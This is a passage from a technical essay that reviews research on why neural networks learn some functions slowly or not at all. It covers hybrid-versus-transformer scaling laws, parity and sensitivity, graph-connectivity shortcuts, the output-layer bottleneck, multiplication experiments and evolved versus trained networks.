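L is the loss on new text, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the added loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the added loss from limited data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow. With β = 0.22, for example, doubling the data reduces the third term by 14%.

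When all five constants were free to vary, many combinations fitted almost equally well, and the differences between architectures were too uncertain to interpret. So the researchers set both exponents to 0.22 for every architecture and refitted the other three constants. The data coefficient B was then 83.7 for the hybrid (95% interval 80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for the transformer (88.7 to 102.0).

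If the other terms are equal, the two models reach the same loss when 94.9/D_t^0.22 = 83.7/D_h^0.22, where D_t and D_h are their numbers of training tokens. Therefore

D_t / D_h = (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

A coefficient only 12% lower saves this much because loss falls slowly as data increases, so even a small improvement normally takes a lot more text.

But the other terms are not quite equal. The same fit gives the hybrid a slightly higher E, 1.597 against 1.569. With seven billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

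| | E | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.569 | 0.490 | 0.149 | 2.208 |
| Hybrid | 1.597 | 0.478 | 0.132 | 2.207 |

On these numbers, the hybrid's advantage almost disappears at full scale, but the real models finished with losses of 2.14 for the hybrid and 2.17 for the transformer. The fit with free exponents predicts both losses to within 0.3%, but its estimates of the token saving are imprecise. It estimates that a seven-billion-parameter transformer needs 1.68 times as many tokens as a hybrid of the same size to reach a fixed loss, with an interval from 0.91 to 3.47. The researchers made this projection for six model sizes, and only at three billion parameters does the interval exclude a ratio of 1, which would mean no saving.

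The evidence that hybrids learn faster is stronger within the range of the small experiments. At 10^20 arithmetic operations, the fitted loss is 2.71 for the hybrid and 2.78 for the transformer, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. This result and the full-size run together make a real gain likely, though its size at larger scales is uncertain.

### Many small tasks

Being able to track swapped cups does not obviously explain any of this, since few MMLU questions involve anything like it. Merrill and colleagues' explanation builds on *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which treats what a network learns as a long list of separate skills or facts. The network either has each one or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used ones first.

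Suppose the k-th most common task accounts for a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(a+1), for some positive number a. Once the network has learned the n most common tasks, both the remaining tasks' share of tokens and the loss that better learning could still remove are roughly proportional to 1/n^a. If every task takes T relevant examples to learn, a task that comes up once per million tokens takes T million tokens to learn. Learning n tasks therefore takes an amount of text D proportional to T·n^(a+1). Solving for n and substituting gives a remaining loss proportional to (T/D)^(a/(a+1)). This is a smooth power law like the third term of the scaling law, even though the network learns each task in a single jump.

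Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial data. For language models, they tentatively found that the frequencies of automatically identified skills roughly follow the right pattern.

Merrill and colleagues add expressive power to this account. They assume that an architecture cannot express a share ε of the tasks, chosen at random regardless of how often they occur. It can still approximate those tasks, for example by memorising answers to common cases. Five cups allow ten swaps, so there are a thousand sequences of three swaps and a million sequences of six. A network without a general method for combining swaps would need many more examples than one that can represent the rule.

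In their notation, an expressible task takes T relevant examples and C parameters to learn, and learning it reduces the loss on its tokens from L₀ to L₀ − Δ. An inexpressible task takes T′ examples and C′ parameters, which are at least as large, and reduces the loss by Δ′, which is at most Δ. Their theorem then says that, to a close approximation,

L(D) − L∞ is proportional to B_ε / D^(a/(a+1)), with B_ε = (1−ε)·Δ·T^(a/(a+1)) + ε·Δ′·T′^(a/(a+1))

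L(N) − L∞ is proportional to A_ε / N^a, with A_ε = (L₀ − L∞)·(C + ε(C′ − C))^a

L∞ = L₀ − (1−ε)Δ − εΔ′

The first line describes a network limited only by data, and the second describes a network limited only by size. L∞ is the loss that remains when the limited resource becomes unlimited. If inexpressible tasks are harder to learn or yield less, reducing ε lowers the loss for any amount of data and any network size but does not change the exponents.

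As a worked case, take an exponent a/(a+1) of 0.22 and let both kinds of task reduce the loss equally once learned. Suppose the hybrid can express everything, while the transformer cannot express 8% of tasks and needs 100 times as many examples for each of those. Then the transformer's data coefficient is larger by a factor of

0.92 + 0.08 × 100^0.22 ≈ 1.14

and it needs 1.14^(1/0.22), or about 1.8 times, as much text. So a gap in a small minority of tasks could in principle produce the saving that the scaling law implies.

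### How much the theorem explains

Other values fit the observed saving just as well. The result is also about 1.8 if the transformer cannot express 20% of tasks and needs ten times as many examples for them, or if it cannot express 2% and needs ten thousand times as many. Nobody has measured ε or T′ for real text, so agreement with the observed saving is a weak test.

The theorem's main assumption, that some tasks take more data for the transformer, is close to its conclusion that the transformer needs more data overall. Merrill and colleagues present the result as a plausible explanation and warn against relying on its exact quantities. They found no clear difference between the architectures' exponents, which agrees with the theorem. However, the intervals were wide, and any improvement that saves a constant proportion of the data would also leave the exponents unchanged.

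Their measurements narrow down which version of the theorem could be right. If the transformer gained less from inexpressible tasks even after learning them, the hybrid should have a lower E, and it doesn't. If those tasks took more parameters, the hybrid should have a clearly lower A, but the difference in A is too small to be sure of. Merrill and colleagues conclude that the measurements best match a version in which the transformer can eventually learn every task equally well with the same number of parameters, and only needs more examples. This does not fit well with the reason for expecting it to need more examples, since a large table of memorised cases should take more parameters too.

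*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with longer training. An alternative "domino" model also assumes separate skills but predicts equal exponents for network size and training time, which seems closer to published results.

Some direct evidence suggests that transformers need more data than recurrent models to learn state tracking. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026), a transformer trained to track rearrangements of three objects learned its training sequences but failed on new ones, while two recurrent models succeeded on sequences of up to 1,000 steps. Three objects are few enough for a fixed-depth transformer to track by counting, so the TC0 limit does not rule out this task. The transformer was still slower to learn it, so the number of examples a task takes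 depends on more than whether the architecture can express it.

### Removing the negative eigenvalues

If the hybrid learns faster because it can track swaps, removing that ability should slow its learning. Merrill and colleagues trained hybrids without the negative eigenvalues that allow a layer to perform an exact swap. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text (lower is better), averaged over mathematics, programming and general questions.

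| Architecture | About 760 million parameters | About 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| The same, without negative eigenvalues | 0.714 | 0.667 |
| Hybrid with Mamba2 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 0.722 | 0.677 |

Removing the negative eigenvalues made almost no difference. The two versions were within 0.009 of each other at six of the seven sizes, with each ahead at some, and the version with negative eigenvalues led by 0.029 at the other. This is the cleanest comparison in the table because the two versions have the same number of parameters. The transformer has fewer parameters than the Gated DeltaNet models (1.28 billion against the hybrid's 1.48 billion at the largest size), which may explain part of its deficit here.

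The Mamba2 results fit the theory better. Mamba2 is a recurrent layer with no expressive power beyond TC0. At the largest size, the Mamba2 hybrid fell behind the transformer, while the Gated DeltaNet hybrid stayed ahead. But the Mamba2 hybrid had beaten the transformer at most smaller sizes without the extra expressive power. The two recurrent layers also differ in other ways, such as how they overwrite old information.

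The hybrid may also learn faster because its training is more stable. As training went on, sudden jumps in gradient size became more common in Olmo 3 but stayed rare in the hybrid. If recurrent layers make the loss landscape smoother, gradient descent could train the hybrid faster even on functions that both architectures can represent.

Other hybrids also suggest that swaps are not the explanation. Kimi Linear, Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 use Gated DeltaNet or a close variant without negative eigenvalues. Comparing their scores with Olmo Hybrid's reveals little about the effect of architecture, because the training data differ so much. For instance, Kimi Linear scores 68.5 on the mathematics tests and Olmo Hybrid 55.1, but Qwen 3, an ordinary transformer trained on six times as many tokens, scores 67.2. The attention layers also differ. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention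 Decoders* (2026) notes that Qwen3-Next adds a gate to its attention, which Olmo Hybrid does not have.

*Every Attention Matters* (2025) provides a more useful comparison, fitting scaling laws to hybrids and pure transformers from the same developers. The hybrids had consistently lower loss, and with large training budgets a design with seven recurrent layers for every attention layer did well. Their recurrent layers use linear attention. Merrill and colleagues point out that basic linear attention cannot do the hard kind of state tracking, so the hybrids' advantage probably had some other source.

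Recurrent layers save memory and time on long texts as well as adding expressive power, so the spread of hybrids doesn't show that developers value the expressive power. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), the speed advantage appears at around 8,000 tokens, and some recent hybrids combine recurrent layers only with short-range attention, which keeps memory use constant at any text length.

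### Which words the hybrid predicts better

Li and Merrill (2026), who both helped create Olmo Hybrid, compared the full-size models one token at a time in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*. They gave both models the same text and recorded the probability each assigned to the actual next token. The hybrid assigned about 3.9% more probability to content words such as nouns and verbs, but only 2.4% more to function words such as "of" and "the". Its advantage almost disappeared when the next token continued a long phrase that had already appeared, which attention can look up and copy. The advantage was also smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones.

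Average loss can hide such differences. A purely recurrent network and a transformer, each with one billion parameters, had similar average losses. The recurrent network was better at predicting content words in new phrases, but clearly worse wherever the text repeated five tokens in a row.

Li and Merrill also wrote artificial tests. In one, the model reads a text that describes two people with different attributes, followed by filler, and must then name the person with a particular attribute. The hybrid stayed above chance at every distance up to 1,024 tokens, while the transformer fell below chance at some intermediate distances. When the task was to close a bracket opened earlier, the transformer did better at every distance.

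Li and Merrill think the hybrid is better at keeping track of what is going on in a text, such as who has which object. That is a reasonable explanation of the pattern, but it doesn't clearly involve expressive power. In the test with two people, nothing changes, so the model only has to remember which attribute belongs to whom and look it up later. A transformer can represent that easily, so a hybrid that does better on this test seems to have been more effective at learning something both models can represent.

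### Simpler kinds of state tracking

Swapping is the hardest kind of update, and ordinary text may depend more on easier ones. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes four levels, which are easiest to see in a program:

| Kind of update | Example |
|---|---|
| A value that never changes | x = 4, once and for all |
| Overwriting with a new value | x = 4, and later x = 2 |
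| Updating from the old value | x = x + 5 |
| Exchanging values between variables | x, y = y, x |

The study proves that Gated DeltaNet can handle all problems of the overwriting kind even without negative eigenvalues. Whether a transformer can do so depends on the precision of its numbers. With a fixed number of bits throughout, standard models of transformers can handle only the first level or slightly more. If the number of bits grows with the length of the text, an idealised transformer can handle the first three levels.

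In practice, the recurrent layers had a large advantage on long sequences. The researchers trained networks with 275 million parameters on up to 256 updates and tested them on up to 64,000 updates. Transformers learned the first two levels at the training lengths but became unreliable on longer sequences. Recurrent networks and hybrids remained nearly perfect on the first three levels, with or without negative eigenvalues.

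This could reconcile the expressive-power explanation with the eigenvalue result. Perhaps language models benefit from reliably overwriting facts, which both versions of Gated DeltaNet can do. Supporting that explanation would require evidence that such updates are common enough in ordinary text to matter, and the study does not establish how much they account for the differences between architectures. It does find that many samples of real code are highly sensitive to changes in intermediate values, which is typical of the two harder levels.

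The researchers also tested the finished Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid without training them on the task. Both did well on values that never change and reached about 90% on overwriting. On swaps, both scored no better than guessing among five answers at every length, even with the best of six ways of presenting the problem. Olmo Hybrid's layers can represent exact swaps, and small networks of the same design learn them when trained to do so. Since the full-size model showed no sign of this ability after pretraining, the ability is unlikely to be why pretraining went faster.

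## Solutions a network can represent but training does not find

Gaps between what a network can represent and what it learns, like Olmo Hybrid's failure to follow swaps, are easiest to study on small artificial tasks. A researcher can write down a correct solution by hand and then check whether training finds one. Researchers have worked most on parity, the task of deciding whether a list of bits contains an even or odd number of ones.

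### Parity and the uninformative gradient

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) gives hand-constructed transformer weights that compute parity for lists of any length. The network has two attention layers and represents each token with nine numbers. Because attention averages, the first layer can compute k/n, the share of the n bits that are ones. The second layer then tests whether position k is even or odd. According to *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026), a single layer is not enough.

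Transformers trained on examples of parity still fail to learn it. Hahn and Rofin (2024) point out in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that older recurrent networks do learn it. A recurrent network needs to store only one bit and flip it whenever the input is a one.

Part of the problem affects every architecture. Suppose the label is the parity of an unknown subset S of the n input bits. If the bits are coded as +1 and −1, the label is χ_S(x), the product of the bits in S. A learner that has found all but one of the relevant bits is right exactly half the time, the same as a learner that has found none, so there is no gain in accuracy from finding only some of the bits to guide the search.

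The gradient makes this precise. Let f(x) be the network's output, and let g(x) be how fast that output changes as some weight w rises. With half the squared error as the loss, averaged over all inputs, the slope for w is

average of f(x)·g(x) − average of χ_S(x)·g(x)

The first term is the same for every S, so only the second can help identify S. There are 2^n possible subsets, and their parities are uncorrelated with one another, so the sum of the squared second terms over all subsets is at most the average of g(x)². For a typical subset, the second term is therefore at most about 2^(−n/2) times the typical size of g. That is about one part in 33,000 for 30 bits and one part in 10^15 for 100 bits, which is lost in the rounding errors of ordinary training. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) proves that this holds at any fixed setting of the weights and for any architecture,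 so a wider or deeper network doesn't help.

Each example is an equation about which bits belong to S, and slightly more than n examples are normally enough to work out S exactly with ordinary algebra. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that even stochastic gradient descent can learn parities in polynomial time if the batches are small enough and the network starts from carefully built weights, which need not depend on S. The usual training set-up averages away the information in the examples. This is a clear failure of the learning algorithm, since both the data and the representation are sufficient.

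Such failures don't require a local minimum, though people often describe them as getting stuck in one. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a different kind of network, a tree in which every node computes exclusive-or, so that n − 1 nodes give the parity of n bits exactly. This network has no bad local minima, at least among solutions with the smallest possible weights. From a half-learned state, there is always a path that lowers the loss, but any such path has order at least n/2, meaning that a short step of length t lowers the loss only by something like t^(n/2). With 100 bits and a step of 0.1, the decrease is around 10^−50, too small for any practical method to detect. These are the flat regions that Minsky expected in 1960 to be worse than minor peaks.

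The difficulty grows quickly with the number of relevant bits. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture, proved under specific assumptions, that an ordinary fully connected network needs on the order of d^(k−1) gradient steps to learn a parity of k bits out of d, for k ≥ 2. With 100 bits, that is about 10,000 steps for three relevant bits and 10^18 for ten. The paper also describes a sequence task in which each symbol of the answer depends on a three-bit parity, and one of the three bits is the previous symbol. If training reveals that symbol, the network has only two bits left to find and can learn the task from a number of examples roughly proportional to the sequence's length. Imitating full answers and then applying standard reinforcement learning fails on the same task.

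### Sensitive functions

The gradient argument applies when the relevant bits are unknown. It doesn't explain why transformers fail on the parity of all the bits, because that task has only one target and a suitable starting point could favour it. Hahn and Rofin offer an explanation specific to transformers, based on the sensitivity of an input, which is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone.

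| Function | Outputs 1 if | Sensitivity with N bits |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | the number of ones is even | N for every input |
| First | the first bit is 1 | 1 for every input |
| Majority | more than half the bits are ones | 0 for most inputs, about N/2 for near ties |

If a transformer averages over N tokens, flipping one bit moves the average by only about 1/N, and to compute parity the rest of the network must reverse its answer in response. With 100 bits, the output has to switch between 0 and 1 every time the share of ones changes by 0.01, so its graph is a zigzag with 100 steep segments. A slight change in the weights shifts the zigzag and makes many answers wrong. Hahn and Rofin prove that when inputs are long, tiny changes to a transformer whose output is highly sensitive to single-bit flips tend to produce a very different function with much lower sensitivity. The sensitive solutions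 are therefore isolated, each in a very narrow minimum of the loss. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) also links functions that combine many bits to larger weights and sharper curvature.

Average sensitivity can't be the whole explanation, because some functions with low average sensitivity also require the network to detect a single bit among many. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines the full sensitivity profile, which records how many inputs have each possible sensitivity. It also requires the output to clear the threshold between yes and no by a fixed margin, which excludes networks whose outputs get closer to the threshold as inputs get longer.

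Their results depend on layer normalisation, a standard step that subtracts the mean from a vector's entries and then divides them by √(σ² + ε), where σ² is their variance. Dividing by a very small number magnifies small differences, so this step can restore a signal that averaging has nearly erased. The constant ε prevents division by zero, but it also caps the magnification. For any positive ε, the influence of one bit on the final output still shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the input length, and for long enough inputs the network can compute only a constant. Real networks use a positive ε, so for very long inputs this is, strictly speaking, a limit on what they can represent, however they are trained.

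With ε set to zero, the magnification has no limit and solutions such as Chiang and Cholak's become possible. Kövér and colleagues prove that they are extremely rare. Let the network have L layers and vectors of length D. If its weights are drawn at random then, with probability 1, it computes a function with at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs of sensitivity zero, for every sufficiently large N. For two layers and vectors of length 65, this is N^11. Parity has no such inputs, so the weight settings that compute it at all lengths have zero volume, and a random draw hits one of them with probability zero. The bias is not just a matter of most functions having low sensitivity. A yes/no function chosen at random has no input of sensitivity zero about 37% of the time.

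Kövér and colleagues call functions without such inputs "provably unlearnable", which is stronger than what they prove. Their theorem also covers the function that returns the first bit, yet every transformer they trained on that function learned it perfectly with strings of 100 bits. They explain that the theorem applies only above some length, which may be longer than any input used in practice. The theorem is also about weights drawn at random, and training does not choose weights that way. In ordinary linear regression, the best solution is often a single point that a random draw would never hit, but gradient descent finds it.

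The experiments give stronger evidence about parity itself. Transformers with random weights, drawn in four ways, had sensitivity at or near zero on nearly all inputs. After training on 10,000 strings of 100 bits, all the networks trained on majority learned it, but those trained on parity never reached the right sensitivity profile. Transformers clearly start with a strong bias against sensitive functions, and this plausibly explains why they fail on parity, though nobody has proved that gradient descent cannot overcome the bias.

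### How many examples would be enough

The volume of good solutions can also be used to estimate how much data a learner needs. In *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that draws weights at random until one setting fits all N training examples. Suppose a share p of all settings computes the right function. A setting that is wrong on more than a share ε of cases fits all N examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, or roughly e^(−εN). When this probability is well below p, most of the settings that fit are wrong on at most a share ε of cases. The learner therefore needs around log(1/p)/ε examples.

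The bound on p starts from C-RASP, a small programming language whose steps count and compare symbols. Any C-RASP program can be converted into a transformer of known size. A larger network can contain this small one if enough of its weights take particular values, mostly zeros that keep the rest of the network from interfering. If M weights must each take one particular value out of Q, then p is at least Q^(−M), and the number of examples needed is about M·log Q/ε. For a network with L layers of width d, M grows in proportion to L·d, while the total number of weights grows with L·d². For example, a seven-operation C-RASP program can check whether brackets are balanced, so a wider transformer with at least seven layers should learn this from relatively few examples.

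For example, if 1,000 weights must be right, each has 256 possible values and the target is 1% error, the formula gives about 550,000 examples. But the learner might need around 10^2408 guesses to find a setting that fits them. The bound shows that the data would be sufficient, but not whether any practical algorithm could use them, which is where learning fails with parity. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues call their bounds preliminary and did no experiments.

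Gradient descent provably succeeds on some tasks. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies targets that average fixed groups of inputs and then apply a simple function. Examples include a basic image-recognition layer and a rule that picks out one relevant group of features. The paper proves that a one-layer transformer recovers the target, with excess loss falling in proportion to 1/T after T training steps. The proof assumes unlimited data and attention that depends only on position. Unlike parity, these targets let gradient descent improve gradually, because getting the weights partly right already reduces the loss.

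### Training data that reward a shortcut

Training finds no working solution for parity, but in other cases it can find one that works on the training data for the wrong reason. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, using graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. The task is to determine whether a path connects each pair of points.

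A correct method uses a table A, with a 1 for every two points joined by a line and for each point paired with itself. Multiplying A by itself gives a positive entry for every pair within two steps of each other, and the k-th power covers every pair within k steps. An attention layer can triple the distance covered, because it compares the rows of the table with one another and then uses the results to combine the same rows, which multiplies three copies of the table. Two layers reach nine steps and three layers reach 27.

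Ye and colleagues prove that a slightly simplified transformer with L layers can solve every graph whose diameter is at most 3^L. A graph's diameter is the number of steps between its two farthest connected points, taking the shortest path. They also prove that if the weights are not negative, the network must fail on some graph with a diameter of 3^L + 1. In practice, two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate on pairs up to nine steps apart, and three-layer networks on pairs up to 27 steps apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances.

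They then trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on random graphs of 20 points, where each pair of points had an 8% chance of being joined by a line. It was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. But it got almost no graph entirely right when the graphs consisted of two separate chains of ten points, or of two separate clusters in which every point was joined to every other point in its cluster. The longest distance in these graphs is nine, which a two-layer transformer can represent, so limited expressive power does not explain the failure.

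The network had learned to judge whether two points are connected largely by how many neighbours each has. In a random graph, two points with many neighbours are usually connected, but in a graph made of two separate clusters, every point has many neighbours and half the guesses are wrong. Under some simplifying assumptions, Ye and colleagues prove that each layer's weights split into a part that combines paths and a part that uses only neighbour counts. Training on disconnected graphs discourages the neighbour-count shortcut, because it predicts connections that don't exist. Training on connected graphs with a diameter above 3^L encourages it, because the path-combining part can't link the most distant points and the shortcut still gives the right answer.

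When trained without graphs of diameter above nine, the same kind of two-layer transformer handled the separate chains and improved on the separate clusters. The architecture and training objective were the same as before.

The shortcut was a failure of learning, but it was caused by a limit on representation, since the network could not solve some of its training examples properly. Adding layers should therefore also have helped, but when Ye and colleagues trained deeper networks on the full data, they failed too, even though three layers can reach 27 steps and no path in a 20-point graph needs more than 19. A smaller experiment suggests that this is because the training data need to extend to the limit of the network's reach but not beyond it. A one-layer network, which can reach three steps, did best overall when the training graphs had diameters of up to three. With a maximum of two,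 it didn't generalise to three, and with a maximum of four, it struggled to learn the method at all.

### The output layer

Part of an architecture can also slow the training of everything below it. The last layer of a language model multiplies a vector h of D numbers by a matrix W to produce V scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. D is usually a few thousand, while V may be over 100,000. Researchers have long known that this gap restricts which sets of probabilities the model can produce. Godey and Artzi (2026) argue in *Lost in Backpropagation* that it also harms learning.

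During training, the error on the V scores is p − y, where p is the list of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the actual next token and 0 elsewhere. The layers below receive Wᵀ(p − y), which has only D numbers, so any part of the error at right angles to all D columns of W is lost. Godey and Artzi measured the lost part in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, and found that it was 95% to 99% as long as the whole error vector.

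This is less severe than it sounds, because the surviving part still has between 14% and 31% of the original length, by Pythagoras's theorem. A random choice of 4,096 directions out of 128,000 would preserve about 18%. The part that disappears consists of changes to the scores that no change to h could produce while W stays fixed, so the lower layers still receive the correct slope of the loss for their own weights. Godey and Artzi show that progress in that direction is slower than it would be if the scores could move freely.

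To separate failures of training from limits on expressive power, one experiment used an invented language in which every text is a single symbol repeated. A transformer can represent this language for any vocabulary, even with a hidden dimension of D = 2. The symbols' vectors can be arranged around a circle, with the hidden vector h pointing towards the right one, and a longer h makes the prediction more certain. The experiment trained a transformer with 106 million parameters and D = 576 on 41 million tokens of this language. The model learned small vocabularies easily. With 131,072 symbols, none of the learning rates tried worked properly, and the texts the model generated switched from one symbol to another.

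The failure is striking, but increasing the number of symbols also reduced the number of training examples of each one. Each symbol appears about 40,000 times in the training data when there are 1,024 symbols, but only about 300 times when there are 131,072. This may account for some of the difficulty.

A second experiment kept the vocabulary fixed. Godey and Artzi trained eight language models with about two billion parameters on 11 billion tokens of web text. All had the same transformer layers, but the last step passed through a narrower vector, which had between 32 and 4,096 numbers depending on the model. The widest model reached the narrowest model's final loss after 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth of the training data. Here the narrow models were also less able to express the right probabilities, so the factor of 16 overstates the effect on learning alone. The models with widths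 of 2,048 and 4,096 differed by 0.55 points in final average benchmark score, which is a better guide to the size of the effect in models of ordinary width.

Godey and Artzi tried three ways to improve the training signal without redesigning the output layer, and all three slowed training. If they are right about the cause, fixing this learning problem may require changing the architecture.

### Multiplication under two diagnoses

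Two studies of multiplication by small networks come to almost opposite conclusions about why it is hard. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers and give the answer directly. After training on 80,800 examples, it got about 81% of the individual digits right but less than 1% of the products. Neither longer training nor using 12 layers helped.

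To see what the network has to do, number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and write a_i and b_j for the digits of the two numbers. Each digit c_k of the product comes from a running sum:

running sum_k = (all products a_i·b_j with i + j = k) + carry from the previous digit

c_k is the last digit of this sum, and the rest is carried. For 12 × 34, the running sums are 2·4 = 8, then 1·4 + 2·3 = 10, then 1·3 plus the carried 1, which is 4. The answer is 408. With four-digit numbers, the digit c_3 depends on ten different products. The network learned the first two digits and the last one almost at once, and c_2 later on, but it never learned the four digits in between.

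Bai and colleagues then changed only the training. At first, each example had the steps of the calculation written out between the question and the answer. After every pass through the data, they removed eight more tokens from the start of these steps, until only the question and the answer were left. The same two-layer network then got 100% of 1,000 new problems right without writing out any steps.

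The successful network worked differently inside from the failed one. Its first layer picked out pairs of digits and stored information about their products at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collected the information needed to compute each digit of the answer. The successful network also arranged the ten digits in a regular pattern, with even digits on one side and odd digits on the other, while the failed network had no obvious pattern.

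This led Bai and colleagues to try a more direct remedy. They added a second term to the loss that rewarded the network when a weighted sum of its second-layer activations matched the running sum for each digit. With this addition and no written steps, the network reached 99% accuracy. They conclude that standard training ends in a local optimum that lacks the necessary long-range connections. The same architecture can clearly represent a better solution, but the loss could also have stopped falling because training reached a very flat region, as with parity. Their measurements don't distinguish between these explanations.

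Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication does not need long-range connections. In long multiplication on paper, each step involves only neighbouring digits. He argues that the long distances appear because researchers write the two numbers in a row and expect a transformer to produce the answer in a fixed number of steps.

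He works in binary and puts a_i·b_j in row i and column j of a grid, with extra empty rows for the carries. A simple rule then updates all the cells at once. Numbers outside the first column move one row down and one column to the left. In the first column, each cell keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the cell below, while adding whatever arrives from its neighbours. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, the grid changes as follows:

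| Row | Start (both columns) | First column after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Read from the bottom, the final column is 1001, which is 9.

Wei trained a neural cellular automaton to carry out this rule. It applies the same 321-parameter network to every cell, with that cell and its eight neighbours as input. It trained on numbers of two to six bits and reached perfect accuracy in 15 seconds. It then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits, whose products have about 2,467 decimal digits, with no errors in the samples tested (50 pairs at each of the greater lengths). Training succeeded from all ten random starting points.

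Five other architectures failed on the same grid with the same kind of training: three versions of a transformer, a Mamba recurrent network and a simple network that processes each cell separately. Wei reports that all of them predicted single steps perfectly during training but broke down when they had to apply the rule repeatedly, and that their accuracy fell to 0% on larger grids. He says the transformers failed because their attention weights depend on the number of cells, so a pattern that works on a small grid becomes noise on a large one. The network that processes cells separately is a poor comparison because it receives no information about what a neighbour is about to pass on, so it could not represent the rule however it was trained. That also makes its reported perfect score on single steps hard to explain.

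The two studies gave their networks very different amounts of help:

| Network | Input | Intermediate results used in training | Correct products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, standard training | Two numbers in a row | None | Under 1% |
| Bai and colleagues, steps removed | Two numbers in a row | Written steps, gradually removed | 100% |
| Bai and colleagues, extra loss | Two numbers in a row | Running sums | 99% |
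| Wei, cellular automaton | Grid of partial products | Correct next grid for every state | 100%, up to 4,096 bits |
| Wei, other architectures | Grid of partial products | Correct next grid for every state | 0% on larger grids |

Wei concludes that multiplication was never as hard as people thought. But his grid contains every partial product before the network starts, so only the adding and carrying remain. He produced the training states by running the correct algorithm, which also supplied the correct next state for each. Every cell also had an input, cos(πv), which is +1 if the cell's value v is even and −1 if it is odd. This gives the network the distinction that makes parity difficult. The network had to learn one step of an algorithm that Wei already knew, and he chose an architecture whose shape matches that step.

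It is still impressive that Wei's network works on numbers almost 700 times longer than any it trained on. Bai and colleagues report only products of four-digit numbers, the size their network trained on. Wei's comparison with the transformers also uses the same grid and form of training throughout, so it is good evidence that a local architecture helps a network apply a learned rule to longer numbers. He doesn't establish that the grid made the rule learnable. To test that, he would have to train the same cellular automaton on final products alone, or give the same step-by-step labels to a transformer that reads the numbers in a row.

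Bai and colleagues have the cleaner evidence about the bottleneck. They kept the architecture fixed and raised accuracy from under 1% to 100% by changing the training signal, so learning was the bottleneck for four-digit products. Wei notes that other researchers found another way, raising a transformer's accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% by combining changes such as writing the answer backwards, adding layers and starting with shorter numbers. For products of any length, architecture and representation matter too, because a network with a fixed number of layers cannot take more steps for longer numbers, whereas Wei's network takes about one step per bit.

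These are small networks, and most learned a single artificial task from scratch. Their failures do not limit current frontier systems, which can write out a long multiplication or run a program that does it. The harder question for general intelligence is where the intermediate results come from. Bai and colleagues could supply written steps and running sums, and Wei could supply every state of the grid, because people already knew how to multiply. On an unsolved problem, the learner would have to discover useful intermediate results itself.

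## How the training method shapes what is represented

In the multiplication experiments, the network that succeeded also had better-organised internal representations, but a network can give good answers without being well organised. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, so two networks can give the same output for every input and still organise information differently. Which setting a network ends up with depends on training rather than expressive power.

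### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. Running a network on every pixel produces a picture that shows its output for every input it will ever get. Each hidden unit's activations across the pixels also form a picture, so researchers can look at every step of the computation.

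One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures with no set target. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then made the next generation by randomly changing the weights in the parents' networks and occasionally adding units and connections. Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered network that does the same calculation. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layout but new random weights, to reproduce the skull.

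The evolved and trained networks produce pictures that look identical, but their internal patterns differ. In the evolved network, the patterns are symmetrical from the early layers onwards, and different units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network's patterns are irregular, and their two sides match only in the final output.

To see how this affects further change, the researchers varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture at each value. In the evolved network, varying one weight opens and closes the mouth, and varying another makes an eye wink. In the trained network, varying single weights distorts the skull in meaningless ways.

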